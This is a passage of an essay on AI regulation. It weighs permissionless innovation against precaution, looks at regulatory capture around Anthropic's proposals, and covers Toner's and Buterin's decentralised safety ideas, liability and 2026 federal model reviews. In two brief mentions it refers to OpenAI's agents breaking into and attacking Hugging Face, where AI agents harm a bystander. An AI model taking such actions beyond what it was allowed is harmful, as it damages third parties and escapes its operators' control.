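In his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the investor Marc Andreessen used Hayek's knowledge problem to argue against all centralised economic control, and described slowing AI as killing the people it might have saved. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, makes a more careful case in his book *Permissionless Innovation*. He thinks people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that regulators should deal with harms as they appear unless somebody can make a compelling case for acting sooner.

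Thierer draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued in 1988 that societies become safer mainly through trial and error. A regulator who demands proof of safety before a trial prevents the trial that would have supplied the proof. The regulator also sees only the mistake of approving a dangerous product, because its victims appear on television. When she delays a useful product, the people it would have saved never learn that it could have helped them.

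Amodei's comparison with aviation seems weak against this argument. The FAA's engineers understand how a wing fails, partly because investigators have spent a century studying crashes. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a frontier model might fail. The break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents have begun to provide evidence, but mostly about systems less capable than the ones regulators would need to judge.

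Some of the people who fear AI most agree with Thierer about this ignorance. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that approving models case by case will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. They conclude that officials would end up approving dangerous work, whereas Thierer concludes that officials should mostly stay out of the way. Trial and error works for most products because people survive the errors, and the two sides disagree mainly about whether society could recover from a serious error with AI.

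To put a hypothetical number on Andreessen's point about lives lost to delay, suppose that slowing AI for a year would postpone treatments that could have saved a million people. Counting only the roughly eight billion people alive today, the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than one in 8,000. Somebody who thinks it would lower the chance by one in a million would expect it to save 8,000 people and lose a million, and should oppose it. Nobody can test either estimate the way they can test a charity's estimate for bednets, so a legislator who votes on a slowdown is largely choosing whose guess to believe.

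In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that generally favours faster innovation, recommend measures that would impose little burden if the danger proved overblown. They also want the government to prepare the option of slowing down before it knows whether it will need it. This approach answers the objection about foresight quite well for disclosure and research into testing. It answers it much less well for permits, which impose a burden whether or not the danger is real.

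### Who gains from the rules

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. Andreessen illustrated the danger with "Baptists and bootleggers", a story the economist Bruce Yandle used to explain odd political alliances. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday sales of alcohol for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted the ban because it removed their legal competitors. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are executives who would profit if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source rivals. He expected the executives to get what they wanted.

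Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece on a conservative site, applies this to Amodei's five principles. The writer argues that people close to Anthropic make up most of the available outside evaluators, so a law requiring audits would put Anthropic's friends in charge of its competitors. This is a reasonable worry about any private auditor, because AI safety is a small field with few funders. It applies much less to government staff, whom Amodei would also allow to do the audits.

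The same piece quotes the complaint that sample legislation reportedly circulated in Congress by Anthropic defines frontier models too broadly. It covers any model trained with 10²⁵ operations, when today's leading models use about 10²⁷. A company could fall under the rules with 1% of the leaders' computing power, although Amodei says the regulation he supports applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies. Compliance costs could ruin a small company even if they were trivial for a trillion-dollar one. Legislators can limit this problem, as California and New York did by setting the threshold ten times higher than the sample. SB 53 also reserves its heaviest duties for companies with large revenues.

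Critics also disagree about what Amodei stands to gain. Some of the posts that Hot Air reproduces say Anthropic has fallen behind and wants the law to hold its rivals back. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf says Anthropic is winning the race. A waiting period that applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own 14-day rule does, would mostly restrain whichever company was ahead. Such a rule might help Anthropic if the posts are right, but would hurt it somewhat if Karpf is right.

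Anthropic's lobbying suggests a different kind of self-interest. In a social media post reproduced by Common Dreams, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised Amodei's November essay but wrote that the company should be judged by its actions. He said the only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft that would override some state laws and let the government block a model only if it threatened imminent catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta likewise fought SB 1047. Companies that expected strict regulation to protect them would have behaved differently, though these companies might still welcome weak federal rules that gave them what Westover and Sheffield call "a stamp of approval".

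Giving officials power is a separate danger. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complained that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the regulators who could switch it off. But in his earlier essay on policy, Amodei asked for protections against political favouritism and wanted to limit the power to block models to four kinds of risk. The November outline is broader, since it would let an agency block models that pose no imminent danger.

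There is some historical support for the fear that emergency powers will last. The economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the US government grew in each crisis of the twentieth century and never shrank back to its earlier size. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later. But safety regulators do give powers back when the law ties them to a particular hazard. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes and let it fly again in November 2020, once Boeing had changed the aircraft. A shutdown power with an expiry date and a stated test for ending it would probably work more like the grounding. The rules in the Center for AI Policy's draft were easier to tighten than to loosen, which made it more likely that the powers would last.

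### Safety without central control

Some people in AI safety share the critics' dislike of central control. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, draws on Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*. Postrel, a former editor of Reason, contrasted "dynamism", in which people experiment, compete and correct one another, with "stasis", in which somebody tries to hold society to a fixed design. In a 2025 essay, Toner argued that many of her colleagues' favourite ideas lean towards stasis because they would keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands. She wanted people who worry about AI to look for ways to make it safe that preserve dynamism.

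Postrel wanted rules, but general ones that let people act on their own knowledge and protected criticism and competition. SB 53 does fairly well by this standard, since each company chooses its own methods and outsiders can criticise them. A permit that depends on an official's view of the applicant's social purpose does badly. A ban on superintelligence is harder to judge because it would forbid a whole line of experiment, but building superintelligence could end all the others if the people who fear it are right.

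Toner has also suggested using what she calls adaptation buffers. A dangerous ability usually appears in the most advanced models some time before it reaches cheaper ones. Society can spend that time on defences, such as repairing software before ordinary criminals can attack it, instead of trying to contain the ability permanently. The approach depends on the interval being long enough, and on the first company to have the ability using it responsibly.

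Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum and a large donor to AI safety, developed a similar idea in 2023 called "d/acc", for defensive acceleration. He wanted people to speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and software that mathematicians can prove has no flaws. Air filters that stop most viruses, for example, would help protect a city against a virus designed with any AI, without officials having to inspect the AI. If governments paid for these technologies, d/acc could involve more planning than an audit law, because governments would be steering investment towards technologies they had picked.

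Buterin doubted that defences would always arrive in time. In 2025 he described a last resort in which industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed an authorisation every week. The signatures would apply to every chip or none, so the bodies could slow the whole industry but couldn't spare a favoured company. This is a clever answer to the fear that regulators will choose winners, but it would still give three institutions extraordinary power over chips worldwide, and a mistake might harm hospitals that relied on the chips along with everyone else.

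### Who decides without a law

Rejecting all these proposals would not spread decisions about AI very widely. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the present course leaves "a handful of unencumbered tech companies" racing for customers and investors. He wants public rules so that Amodei is no longer trusted with so much power, whereas Hot Air treats Amodei's influence as a reason to resist such rules.

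A few competing companies are still very different from a single central planner, because customers can leave OpenAI for Google, which gives both companies a reason to fix what customers dislike. But this doesn't help people who never bought the product. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, it couldn't respond by switching to a competitor, because it wasn't a customer. Bystanders to a dangerous technology are in the same position as the people a planner ignores, and a market doesn't correct that by itself.

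Courts can help because bystanders who are harmed can sue. Liability involves less planning than any other remedy, since no official has to judge a product before anyone uses it. Amodei wants companies to remain liable even when they comply with safety law, and thezvi agrees, though neither thinks this would be enough. A company can pay damages only up to what it owns. If it is worth $1 trillion and causes $10 trillion of harm, nine-tenths of the loss falls on other people, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful about the largest risks.

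The US government has also shown that it can hold back AI models without a licensing law. In June 2026 Trump signed an order creating voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. By late July, Fortune reported, Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found it had similar capabilities. Congress had not written a safety test for those models. A law with published standards and a right of appeal would have limited the discretion of both the officials and the companies.
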